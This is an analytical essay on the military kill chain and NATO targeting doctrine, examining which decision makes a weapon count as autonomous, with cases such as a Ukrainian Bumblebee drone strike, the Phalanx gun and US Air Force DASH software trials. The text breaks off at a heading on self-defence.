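# The kill chain and the human in the loop: which decision classifies a weapon as autonomous

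## The kill chain and the three loop labels

A kill chain is the sequence of steps an armed force follows from noticing a possible target to judging the effect of an attack on it. People can perform some of these steps and machines others. Yet governments, soldiers and campaigners tend to label a whole weapon by whether a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", and much of the argument about which weapons count as autonomous uses these labels.

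An attack in Ukraine in 2025, described in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), shows the difficulty. A surveillance drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka. Another pilot had tried twice to hit the place with ordinary remotely flown drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. A Ukrainian pilot who goes by Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack without its pilot. High over the village, one of its cameras settled on the eastern side of a particular building. Bober checked the picture against a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa flipped a switch, and from then on the drone flew itself. It lost its signal on the way down, so neither man could have called it back. It kept adjusting its heading and speed and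 exploded against an outside wall while another drone filmed.

Lipa and Bober picked the building and decided to attack it, which sounds like a human in the loop. The New York Times offers them as an example of what advocates of that idea want, a trained person who assesses and approves every target. Ideally, the same advocates would also like that person to be able to abort the strike, which Lipa and Bober could not do once the signal had gone. If we consider only that stretch of the flight, the human was out of the loop. The label therefore depends on which part of the attack we look at.

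### The six steps

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an engagement with an unplanned target into six steps, abbreviated F2T2EA and colloquially called the "kill chain".

- Find: a sensor or a person detects something that may be a target.
- Fix: the force confirms what the thing is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it.
- Track: sensors stay on the target so that nobody loses it.
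- Target: staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the restrictions that apply, and obtain approval to attack.
- Engage: the order goes to whoever operates the weapon, and the attack takes place.
- Assess: the force gathers information on the result and judges whether the attack achieved its purpose.

The list grew out of a slogan from General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that early in the next century it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". His version ended at "target"; "engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Because the sequence began as a claim about sensors, it shows only roughly who decides what. Italy's reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) mention a variant that adds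 "exploit" between engaging and assessing.

The US Air Force notes that the steps can also run in parallel, and that an armed drone detecting a target with its own sensors may find and fix it almost at once. If the sensors lose the target, the force may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

For a chain with the clock running, Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, goes back to the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003 a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber got new orders, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Roughly four fifths of that hour had gone by before the aircraft turned towards Baghdad, which is worth remembering when a discussion of human control starts with the weapon. (The strike missed its man. US troops captured Saddam alive that December.)

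The Borysivka attack fits the six steps well enough. A surveillance drone, and presumably someone watching its pictures, found the target. Bober fixed the target with the help of the Bumblebee's camera. Somebody gave Lipa the mission and a drone that could survive jamming, which belongs to the target step. Lipa ordered the engagement and software carried it out. The software also tracked the target, since it had to keep its sensors on the building all the way down. Lipa assessed the result from the second drone's video. He did not know whether the explosion had hurt anyone, but he judged that the Russians would now move. People made the final decision at most of these steps, and Lipa and the software shared the engage step.

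### In, on and out of the loop

A loop here is a decision process that takes in information and ends in an action. With a weapon, the information concerns a possible target and the action is an attack. The idea comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, then reads the temperature again. If a person has to approve each switch on or off, there is a human in the loop. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), traces the phrase back to at least 1965, when a review written for NASA sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without.

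The wording of the three labels that DiNapoli still cites comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

- Human in the loop: robots that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". In a follow-up paper Human Rights Watch (2013) gave the armed drones of the day as its example. The drone watches, and a person who may be sitting on another continent decides whether it fires.
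- Human on the loop: weapons able to "select targets and deliver force under the oversight of a human operator", where that operator "can override the robots' actions". The Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends frigates, belongs here according to the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). It can choose and engage targets by itself while a person supervises.
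- Human out of the loop: robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction". The Advisory Council on International Affairs names the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will attack, but not which one, and after activation they cannot stop it.

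In 2012 Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. It listed the Harpy among their "precursors", systems in which people still controlled the decision to use lethal force. Three years later, the Dutch council classified the same drone as out of the loop. Both descriptions can be defended because the two bodies applied the label to different decisions. A person decides to launch a Harpy, but no person decides which radar it hits.

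The line between "on" and "out" is also unclear. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with supervision so limited that the human might as well be absent. It quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer on an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds and gives its operator about half a second to overrule it. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, instead recommends a response, and its operator must decide almost immediately whether to give the command to fire. Under the 2012 wording, the Iron Dome operator is in the loop and a person with only a veto is on it, though neither has much time to think.

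### One loop or several

All three labels refer to *the* loop, which assumes that there is one process with one decision in it, and that the human's role can be defined relative to that decision. The definitions fit this assumption poorly, because each covers two functions, selecting targets and delivering force, and assumes that the human has the same role in both. At Borysivka people did the selecting and software delivered the force. One can still call the human "in the loop" because nothing would have happened without Lipa's switch, but this treats the switch as the decision that counts and leaves out the descent that followed.

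*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines the same three relationships for machines in general. With a human in the loop, a machine performs a function for a while and then waits for human input. With a human on the loop, it performs the function alone while someone supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Each label applies to a particular function, so Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is "meaningless" to call a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without saying which task it performs by itself. A land mine and a toaster both leave the human out of the loop once activated, and both can work by a simple mechanical switch, yet nobody would regulate them alike. A self-driving car may steer itself while its passenger chooses the destination.

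For weapons, Scharre and Horowitz list such functions as acquiring, identifying and tracking possible targets, aiming, choosing and ranking specific targets, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. On this approach Borysivka gets at least two labels, because the human was in the loop for the choice of building but out of it for the end of the dive.

A label can even change in mid-flight. The New York Times also watched a test of Underdog, a module that another Ukrainian company makes for attaching to drones. The pilot put a cursor on a moving car, selected an autonomous attack and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived, and just before impact he took over and steered it away. He was on the loop, as the 2012 definition uses the term, for as long as his radio link lasted. If a jammer had cut the link during the dive, he would have been out of the loop, even though the drone, the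 software and the target were the same. Such modules exist because of jamming, so losing the link would not be unusual.

Other weapons divide the work the opposite way from the Bumblebee. In September 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* on a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb, the choice Lipa and Bober had kept for themselves. A person had still shaped the attack beforehand by drawing a map that the drone relied on.

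The press still uses the single label. After a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians in July 2026, Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported experts' view that these were probably the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". The label alone doesn't make clear which decision the experts meant. According to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with still-readable object-recognition code that specified what the drone should look for. The experts' description seems right if the loop is the choice of that particular target, but if it includes the decision to send the drone out and the instructions it carried, people were in the loop from the start.

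The wording matters because the labels appear in rules as well as in newspapers. In 2021 an officer in the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. A 2024 White House framework bars federal agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. DiNapoli, who collects these examples, wants the Department of Defense to drop the idea, partly because where the human stands depends on how one draws the loop. Official definitions of autonomous weapons mostly avoid the word "loop" and depend, as Sari (2026) observes, on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. But that test also singles out part of the kill chain, and someone has to explain why that part should determine whether a weapon is autonomous.

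Can one label describe a system with several decision points, meaning points where a person or a machine settles which way the process goes? And if one step has to determine the label, which step should it be? The second question remains even if the answer to the first is no. A treaty or a military regulation has to specify which weapons it covers, and its drafters may need to pick a single step even if they accept that the choice leaves a good deal out. They could pick the selection of the target, as most definitions do, the moment when a person activates the weapon, or the step that confirms the target is lawful. At Borysivka people did all three, but no one could intervene in the last part of the drone's attack.

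## What is decided at each of the six steps

Classifying a weapon as autonomous based on a single step requires knowing what people or machines decide at that step. The names of the six steps don't indicate this well. For example, the "target" step alone may include decisions made by three different people.

The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), an edition of the joint targeting manual that has since been replaced, lists the inputs and outputs of each step. It also separates find, fix, track and assess, which depend mostly on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, from target and engage, which take more people, force and decision-making. Roughly, the first three steps produce information about a target, and the next two commit somebody to attacking it. But people and machines also make many decisions while gathering information, and the person who approves the attack never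 reviews some of them.

### Find, fix and track

The find step starts from a commander's priorities and a collection plan, which names the areas that sensors should watch. Someone has also decided beforehand what the sensors are for. The US Air Force tells commanders to "anticipate results, not request unfocused detection". Staff then sort each detection. They may confirm it as a target already in the plan, treat it as a new one that needs quick action, pass it to the planners for later, keep watching, or discard it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list. The step ends when somebody nominates a potential target for a closer look.

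When software does the detecting, part of that decision is a threshold for how closely a sensor reading must resemble a missile launcher before the software reports one. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. With a low threshold, the software might report nine of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles, or about 20 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its reports would be correct. With a higher threshold, it might report only six launchers and two false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold decides, before any particular vehicle comes into view, how many launchers to miss for the sake of fewer false alarms. Staff can still catch a false alarm at the fix step, but nobody will look again at a launcher that the software never reported.

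In the fix step, staff should positively identify the potential target, locate it precisely enough for the weapon, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. They point more sensors at it and match up the results, such as video, radio emissions and the transponder signals that mark friendly aircraft. Software can do much of this matching. Sometimes a closer look requires pulling a surveillance aircraft off its planned task. The air component commander, who runs the air campaign, may have to make that decision, though the Air Force notes that staff in the combat operations division, who manage the current day's missions, can often make it themselves. The main decision at this step is how much certainty is enough. The time estimate is also a judgement, and a short window leaves less time for every later check.

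A wrong identification is hard to recover from because the later steps rely on it. The first input that the joint manual lists for the track step is a "positively identified target". If Bober had matched the camera picture to the wrong building at Borysivka, the Bumblebee would have kept its sensors on that building just as reliably. In Baghdad in 2003, the B-1 bomber struck within an hour of the report on Saddam Hussein, but the crew, however skilled, could not have corrected the report if it was wrong or already out of date.

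Tracking seems to involve the fewest decisions of all. In the joint manual it begins once there is a definite fix and ends only when someone has determined the effect of the attack, so it continues all through the target and engage steps. Somebody has to decide which sensor stays on which target, and which target goes unwatched as a result. If the track breaks, a person or a program must also judge whether a vehicle that reappears is the same vehicle. Tracking software makes this judgement constantly, by comparing each new reading with where it expects the target to be, and it drops a track after too long without a match. When two similar trucks pass each other, it may attach the identification to the wrong one. The identification was right and so was the approval, and the weapon still hits the wrong truck. (Buildings do not swap places, which made Borysivka an easy case in this respect.)

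The Air Force also describes how staff can use recorded sensor data to trace a target back to where it came from, such as a base camp. It considers this method especially useful in campaigns like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The track step of one engagement then serves as the find step of another.

### Target and engage

The target and engage steps together involve at least six separable decisions: declaring the object hostile, positively identifying it, choosing a weapon, authorising the attack, releasing the weapon and, if necessary, aborting. The first two do not fall entirely within either step.

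Declaring an object hostile is part of what the US military calls combat identification, which means characterising the object well enough to support a decision on whether to engage it. The Air Force distinguishes three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of aircraft or vehicle it is; and, where possible, its intent, judged for example by its course relative to friendly forces. Positive identification is narrower and rests on what people or sensors can observe, such as the object's appearance or electronic emissions. An observer can positively identify a type of jet without knowing whether its pilot means to attack.

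Official accounts place these decisions at different points. The joint manual puts positive identification in the fix step, and calls for combat identification before and throughout the engagement. In the Air Force's version, someone confirms that the target is hostile during the engage step. Italy's reservation to NATO's doctrine also puts positive identification in the fix step, but only for unplanned targets. So a rule that a person must "identify the target" would leave open whether the person has to do so before staff choose a weapon or just before its release, and people can enter the target area between those two points.

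Staff then check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted targets. They also estimate the harm to anyone nearby. Their choice of weapon depends on factors such as fuel, weather and what the nearest aircraft is carrying. The Air Force warns that an aircraft diverted to an unplanned target may arrive with an unsuitable munition, and that haste leaves less time to consider fuse settings or the direction of attack. A mistake in choosing or using the weapon can kill bystanders even if the target is correct.

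Who authorises the attack varies. For a target in the day's plan, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to engage once the commander has approved the mission. For an unplanned target, the Air Force wants that authority to go to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the operators. The air component commander may delegate it to the director of the operations centre or to the chief of combat operations. A crew may have to wait for a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft to clear the attack, or it may receive the authority in advance, with criteria to meet before releasing a weapon. For some sensitive targets, only someone above the joint force commander can approve the attack. All these arrangements have a human in the loop, who may be a pilot looking at the target or a senior official who has read a summary.

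The person who approves the attack relies on the earlier steps. If the target has been misidentified but the location is correct and the weapon is suitable, that person will probably approve the attack, because a mistaken identification looks the same on the page as a correct one.

Release is a separate decision, because the order has to reach the operator, who has to understand it and act on it. Aborting is also a separate decision. The joint manual calls for identification to continue during the engagement in case something changes that might affect the decision, but this only helps if somebody can still act on the change. A pilot can turn back before dropping an unguided bomb but cannot stop it afterwards. Lipa had no way to call off the Bumblebee once its signal had gone. Some weapons therefore have no decision point for aborting, even where doctrine calls for one.

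### Trials of software at the target step

The US Air Force has been testing software for some of these decisions in a series of exercises in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first, in April 2025, brought American and Canadian operators together with software developers for two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

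DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, focused only on choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Six industry teams and one military team took part. The developers watched crews do the job without software, then built and tested tools to help them. Finally, the organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour.

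That is about 300 solutions per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans before a mobile launcher drives off, so in practice the crew will consider whatever the software ranks highest. The Department of War also mentions one case where a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Whoever makes such adjustments strongly influences which weapon the crew uses. The exercise took the identification of the target as given, so it could not test whether choosing weapons faster leaves people any time to notice that the identification is wrong.

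DASH 3 set a broader task in September 2025. Seven teams again built tools, this time for American, Canadian and British operators who had to produce courses of action. These are sequences of moves that serve a commander's intent, such as a long-range attack with its refuelling and jamming support, or the transfer of aircraft to another base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives results reported by Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the series. The software needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

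These numbers compare the best software with typical people, and Henley does not report who judged the plans or by what standard. The simulation also lacked proper weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. One American operator, Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from a language model. On this evidence, software can already do much of the planning work within the target step faster than people, and sometimes better. People kept the final decision in both exercises, so the usual label would be "human in the loop", as it would have been before they used the software.

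### Assess

In the joint manual, the assess step begins with a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did. Intelligence staff usually make this estimate from video or other sensor data, and a fuller assessment follows. Assessing effects other than physical damage can take weeks or months.

The assessment step can lead to another attack. Under the joint manual, the first estimate is generally not enough to recommend one. If a miss is confirmed, however, a second attack may be authorised, depending on the target's priority and which weapons are available. The Air Force adds that the most fleeting targets may require a very quick assessment so that a recommendation comes in time.

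Neither of the two conditions for attacking again after a miss requires identifying the target again. Combat identification should continue throughout an engagement, but a hurried second attack may well rely on the first identification. If that was wrong, the force attacks the wrong target again. The assessment itself can also be wrong. If staff wrongly report a hit, the enemy's launcher survives and nobody goes back for it. If they wrongly report a miss, the second weapon may land among people who have come to help the wounded. A machine that assesses its own attack and may fire again is therefore deciding on a new attack each time.

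### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx has done this for decades. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. According to the US Navy, it is the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess kills, on its own. These abilities don't depend on recent advances in AI. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a page from a US Defense Department site on the 1991 Gulf War, dates the operational tests to 1977 and the start of production to 1978.

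Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website and so a weak source, says the whole engagement takes about 6 to 8 seconds, from when the search radar first detects a missile until the gun has destroyed or missed it. For a supersonic missile, it gives 3 or 4 seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the Navy, is consistent with these figures. It describes threats "seconds from impact" and automated responses faster than human reactions.

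A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers roughly two kilometres in seven seconds. In that time the Phalanx has to detect it, track it, calculate where to aim, fire, observe where the rounds go, correct its aim and fire again. General Dynamics' *Naval Platform Systems* gives the gun's higher rate of fire as 4,500 shots a minute and its magazine as 1,550 rounds. At that rate, 75 rounds a second, the gun would empty its magazine in less than 21 seconds, and a two-second burst uses about a tenth of it. The assess step is therefore urgent, because the gun must stop early enough to have rounds left for the next missile. GulfLINK's list of automatic functions includes this decision as its last item, "cease fire".

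| Step | Unplanned target in an air campaign | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Staff sort detections by the commander's priorities | Search radar detects an object |
| Fix | Staff identify and locate the object | Computer evaluates whether it is a threat |
| Track | Sensors follow it while staff watch for a lost track | Tracking radar follows it |
| Target | Staff check restrictions and choose a weapon, and someone with authority approves | The weapon is already fixed, and the crew gave its approval by selecting automatic mode |
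| Engage | An operator releases the weapon | Computer aims and fires |
| Assess | Staff judge the result and may recommend another attack | Computer judges the result and keeps firing or stops |

The target step, the slowest one in an air operations centre, has almost disappeared here, because there is no weapon to choose and the crew dealt with approval before the missile appeared. The outcome now depends mostly on the evaluation of the threat, and if that is wrong, the gun may have fired before anyone on board has understood what is happening. This has been tolerable partly because of where armed forces use such weapons. Sari points out that they have mostly used autonomous targeting against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to extend it to more kinds of targets and surroundings.

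The division of work between operators and the computer on the Phalanx can also change. RTX's *Last line of defense* describes control stations on the current version, Block 1B, where operators can track and identify a target by sight before the gun engages it. The Navy uses this version against small fast boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles. A person usually has time to look at a boat but not at a supersonic missile, so on the same gun a person may perform the fix step one day and the computer may perform it the next.

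### Current doctrine and other versions of the chain

The US Air Force released a new edition of its targeting publication on 1 May 2026. According to the summary in the Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition takes over 50 revised definitions from the joint manual, adds requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, and treats the targeting of unplanned targets as a process rather than a type of mission. The summary mentions no change to the six steps. The new edition also defines "target custody", which in military usage broadly means knowing continuously where a target is and that it is still the same target. On that reading, keeping custody includes judging whether the target is still the same one, and tracking software gets this wrong when it confuses two trucks.

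The joint manual has also changed. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026, allowing more use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the new version as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That sounds like a human on the loop, but the phrase does not specify which actions the AI initiates, and these could range from turning a camera towards a truck to firing at it.

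The six-step version grew out of the US Air Force's language of the 1990s, and other parts of the military divide the work differently. *Targeting*, an older US Army manual for all the services, describes locating, identifying, tracking, attacking and evaluating targets. It makes identification a separate step but not approval, which has to happen somewhere before the attack. Another sequence is F3EAD, short for find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate; F3EA leaves off the last step. The joint manual treats F3EAD as a subset of the six steps, suited to targets such as weapons caches and bomb-making sites. "Finish" combines approval and attack, and "exploit" means searching what the attack turns up, such as documents or phones, for clues to the next target. F3EAD therefore has one decision point where the six-step version has two, and adds another after the attack. The US Army's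 *ATP 3-60* gives each version its own appendix.

Benitez proposed a version of the kill chain for newer weapons: find, fix, fire, finish and feedback. "Fire" means committing a munition, and "finish" means striking with the required approval, so a weapon may be in the air before anyone has approved a target for it. The six-step version has no obvious place for a launch before target approval, because its target step comes before its engage step. Benitez's order seems closer to what happens with a drone that circles while it looks for something to attack, and it separates the launch from the decision to strike.

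Field artillery uses D3A: decide, detect, deliver, assess. The "decide" step comes before any target is detected and covers which targets to look for and how to attack them once found. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) similarly notes that much of targeting in general takes place before any force is used. It contrasts the final strike that laypeople tend to picture with the command process described in British doctrine, which identifies, selects and prioritises targets.

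## Decisions made before an engagement begins

Other people may have been working on a planned target for months before a pilot starts the six steps of an engagement against it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) arranges their work in a cycle of six phases. All six steps of the engagement belong to the fifth phase, so four phases of decisions come before them.

| Phase | What it settles | Who decides | Result |
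|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | Which kinds of target serve the campaign | The joint task force commander, within political limits | A targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Which particular people, places and things are valid targets | Intelligence staff propose, and a validation board decides | Lists of valid, restricted and forbidden targets |
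| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon or other means suits each target, and what else it might harm | Weapons and collateral damage specialists advise | A draft list in order of priority |
| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Which targets to engage, and with which forces | The joint task force commander | An approved list, which is also an order |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | How and when to attack, and whether to go through with it | The air, land, sea and other commands, and their crews | Orders and attacks |
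| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack had the desired effect | Operations and intelligence staff advise the commander | Advice to attack again or to drop the target |

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the tests in this cycle as filters that each shrink the pool of candidates. Some tests are political, operational or legal, and others concern only whether the intelligence is good enough.

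### A planned target

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, describes an attack on a planned target in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs flies out on a rainy night to attack a military compound. Her account begins with the pilot's briefing, but NATO's doctrine describes the steps that should have come before it. The compound might, for example, house an air defence headquarters.

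The broadest restriction on targets is political. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member state has a representative, approves target sets, which are broad groups such as air defences, ground forces or military supplies. A commander who wants to attack something outside these sets must ask for approval. The council can approve air defences as a group without knowing about this compound. Only targets that NATO classes as sensitive are sent back up for individual review, by its own strategic level or by national governments. The joint task force commander, who runs the operation, then works out which of the approved sets matter for the campaign's objectives. If the plan depends on NATO aircraft flying freely, air defences will probably be a high priority.

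In the second phase, intelligence staff take the lead and move from groups of targets to individual ones. They study the enemy's air defences as a system to see which parts depend on which and where it is vulnerable. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reports that this analysis can take many months and may require expertise the staff lack. It gives the example of an oil refinery, where hitting the wrong part could start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair. Analysts record the compound's identity, location, function, significance and description, and add it to a list of candidate targets.

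The staff then check the analysts' work, a step known as vetting. They assess whether the intelligence is correct and whether the enemy uses the compound as described in the file. They do not consider at this stage whether an attack would be lawful or useful. NATO's 2021 edition drops the term "vetting" because NATO regards it as a responsibility of the member states. The edition instead defines "quality control", in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the information behind a target.

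Validation repeats the operational test and adds a legal one. Operations staff lead the process, and a board under the commander or a delegate makes the decision, with intelligence staff and a legal adviser present. The board considers whether the compound still fits the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. Ekelhof adds questions from US Air Force guidance, such as whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if it were not attacked.

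The compound then goes on one of three lists. The joint target list holds valid targets that nobody has yet approved for attack. The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions, such as limits on when or how to attack them. The no-strike list holds places that the law or NATO policy protects.

Allies don't all apply the same legal test. Under NATO's text, if there is doubt whether an object normally used by civilians is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States entered a reservation, recognising no such legal presumption and arguing that one might require more certainty than is realistic in combat. A doubtful building could therefore be excluded as a target under one ally's rules and kept under another's, with people making the decision in both cases.

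In the third phase, specialists match the target with a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts consider the target's location and surroundings, then model how the result would change with a different weapon or time of attack. The expected damage for Ekelhof's compound was low, provided that the crew took the prescribed precautions. The estimate informs but does not replace the commander's judgement of proportionality, the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This phase probably changes more attacks than it prevents, though a target should go no further if the force has no lawful way of hitting it.

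In Ekelhof's account, a board of advisers and representatives of the different forces then presents each target to the commander, who approves it, rejects it or puts it on hold, perhaps for lack of intelligence. Approved targets go on the joint prioritised target list, which NATO defines as a formal order to engage them. Each command receives its own share of that list, which may include targets that other commands proposed, so the F-16 pilot may be attacking a compound that nobody in the air command suggested.

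### What is left for the pilot

The fifth phase begins with more planning, as tactical staff go through much the same questions in greater detail. The pilot in Ekelhof's case receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, a recommendation on weapons, the aim point and a forecast of thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot decides little in the six steps that follow. In the find step, the pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound. Tracking takes almost no effort because the building doesn't move. The target step has mostly taken place on the ground, and when the risk to civilians is low, the pilot often needs no further approval in flight. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence on it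 or analyses the law.

NATO wants every target positively identified before an attack, so one check should still remain. Positive identification covers both the target's function and its location. On this night, the pilot had to take the compound's function from the file and its location from coordinates and satellite navigation. NATO's definition requires observation and analysis of the target, by eye or by sensor, and other people had done both before take-off. If the headquarters had moved out since validation, the F-16 pilot could not have noticed. Surveillance from another aircraft might have detected the change, but somebody would have had to request it.

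### Targets that appear too late

NATO calls the full process deliberate targeting. It produces scheduled targets, which crews attack at a set time, and on-call targets, for which staff prepare an attack without knowing when they will need it. Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up too late for this process, usually within the current 24 hours. These targets may already be on a list but not chosen for attack, known but only partly analysed, or completely unexpected.

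Staff must still develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target, applying the same tests in less time. Sari says they apply the criteria less formally, and he quotes the US joint manual's warning that they may not describe such targets in the same detail. NATO also accepts that attacking a time-sensitive target, which is either an urgent danger or a valuable opportunity that will soon pass, may mean taking a higher risk.

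In the 2003 strike on a Baghdad building where Saddam Hussein was thought to be, most of the checks on the building must have taken place in the 48 minutes between the report and the bomber's new orders. The United States had presumably decided to attack Saddam well before that afternoon, but nobody could have known in advance whether he would be in that building.

In dynamic targeting, the pilot doesn't necessarily make the decisions left open before the mission. The people applying the filters are still mostly elsewhere, and they have to work in a hurry. The briefing may give the pilot little more than an area to patrol and a period of time, with details of any target to follow by radio. Ekelhof notes that those details can be so sparse that the pilot does not know what type of target it is or why anyone wants to attack it.

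Staff plan attacks on on-call targets through deliberate targeting, and the crew normally carries them out through dynamic targeting. A single attack can therefore rely on a careful legal review completed a month earlier and a target identification made in the five minutes before the attack.

### Ekelhof's argument that selection happens in planning

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof uses the cycle to criticise the whole debate on autonomous weapons. She observes that most governments and campaigners agree that people should keep control, but disagree about whether people should control the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. She thinks they start from an outdated idea of targeting as the destruction of enemy forces on the battlefield. News headlines encourage this idea when they say that a strike "targeted" somebody. She describes modern targeting as a process that includes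 the use of a weapon as one part.

The ICRC had introduced the term "critical functions" for what an autonomous weapon does when it selects and attacks targets. Ekelhof replies that people select targets in several phases, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She argues that selection arguably takes place in the second phase, during target development. By the time the weapon arrives, its target has been through analysis, vetting, validation and the commander's approval. A debate that begins with the weapon therefore leaves out most of the people who chose the target and any software that shaped their choice. She would rather discuss autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons.

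Decisions made early in the chain also limit the decisions people can make later. The F-16 pilot cannot reconsider the choice of compound because the pilot doesn't have the information others used to choose it. An official rule that leaves the last decision to a person may therefore leave that person little to decide.

Ekelhof based the article on doctrine and fieldwork. She attended targeting courses and conferences, took part in wargames, observed exercises, and interviewed or talked informally with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and weapon operators. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the article for publication. Most outsiders never get such access, which is a good reason to take her description seriously, but readers without it cannot check much of what she reports,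 since the interviewees remain anonymous. Her evidence comes mostly from the United States and NATO, and she left out Chinese and Russian developments for lack of reliable sources.

Ekelhof's best-known figure, that intelligence personnel arguably perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, is weaker than the rest of her case. It comes from one interview in May 2017 with an intelligence specialist at the Pentagon, who may well have overestimated the profession's contribution. Ekelhof herself calls it an estimate. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work intelligence personnel do, not how many of the decisions they make. Analysts may spend three months on a file that a commander approves or rejects in ten minutes.

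Studies of what goes wrong provide better support. Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which found that reducing civilian casualties from US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. A more recent example is the American bombing of an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed almost 200 people, including children. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, mentions reports that the American intelligence databases may have been out of date, but also considers that the United States may have knowingly accepted a high risk to civilians. In either case, the decisive mistake or choice came before the weapon was released. A person watching its final approach would have been in the loop but might have had no reason to stop it.

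Ekelhof acknowledges that the process often falls short. NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. A force without prepared targets has to react to whatever turns up, which she compares to Whac-A-Mole. Analysing a country's air defences before any conflict with it is also politically awkward for NATO. NATO has since set up a targeting centre at Molesworth in England that prepares target files in peacetime, but the most detailed stage still begins only after the alliance declares a crisis. In a large war against a strong opponent, then, many targets might get far less scrutiny than the compound did.

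### Self-defence

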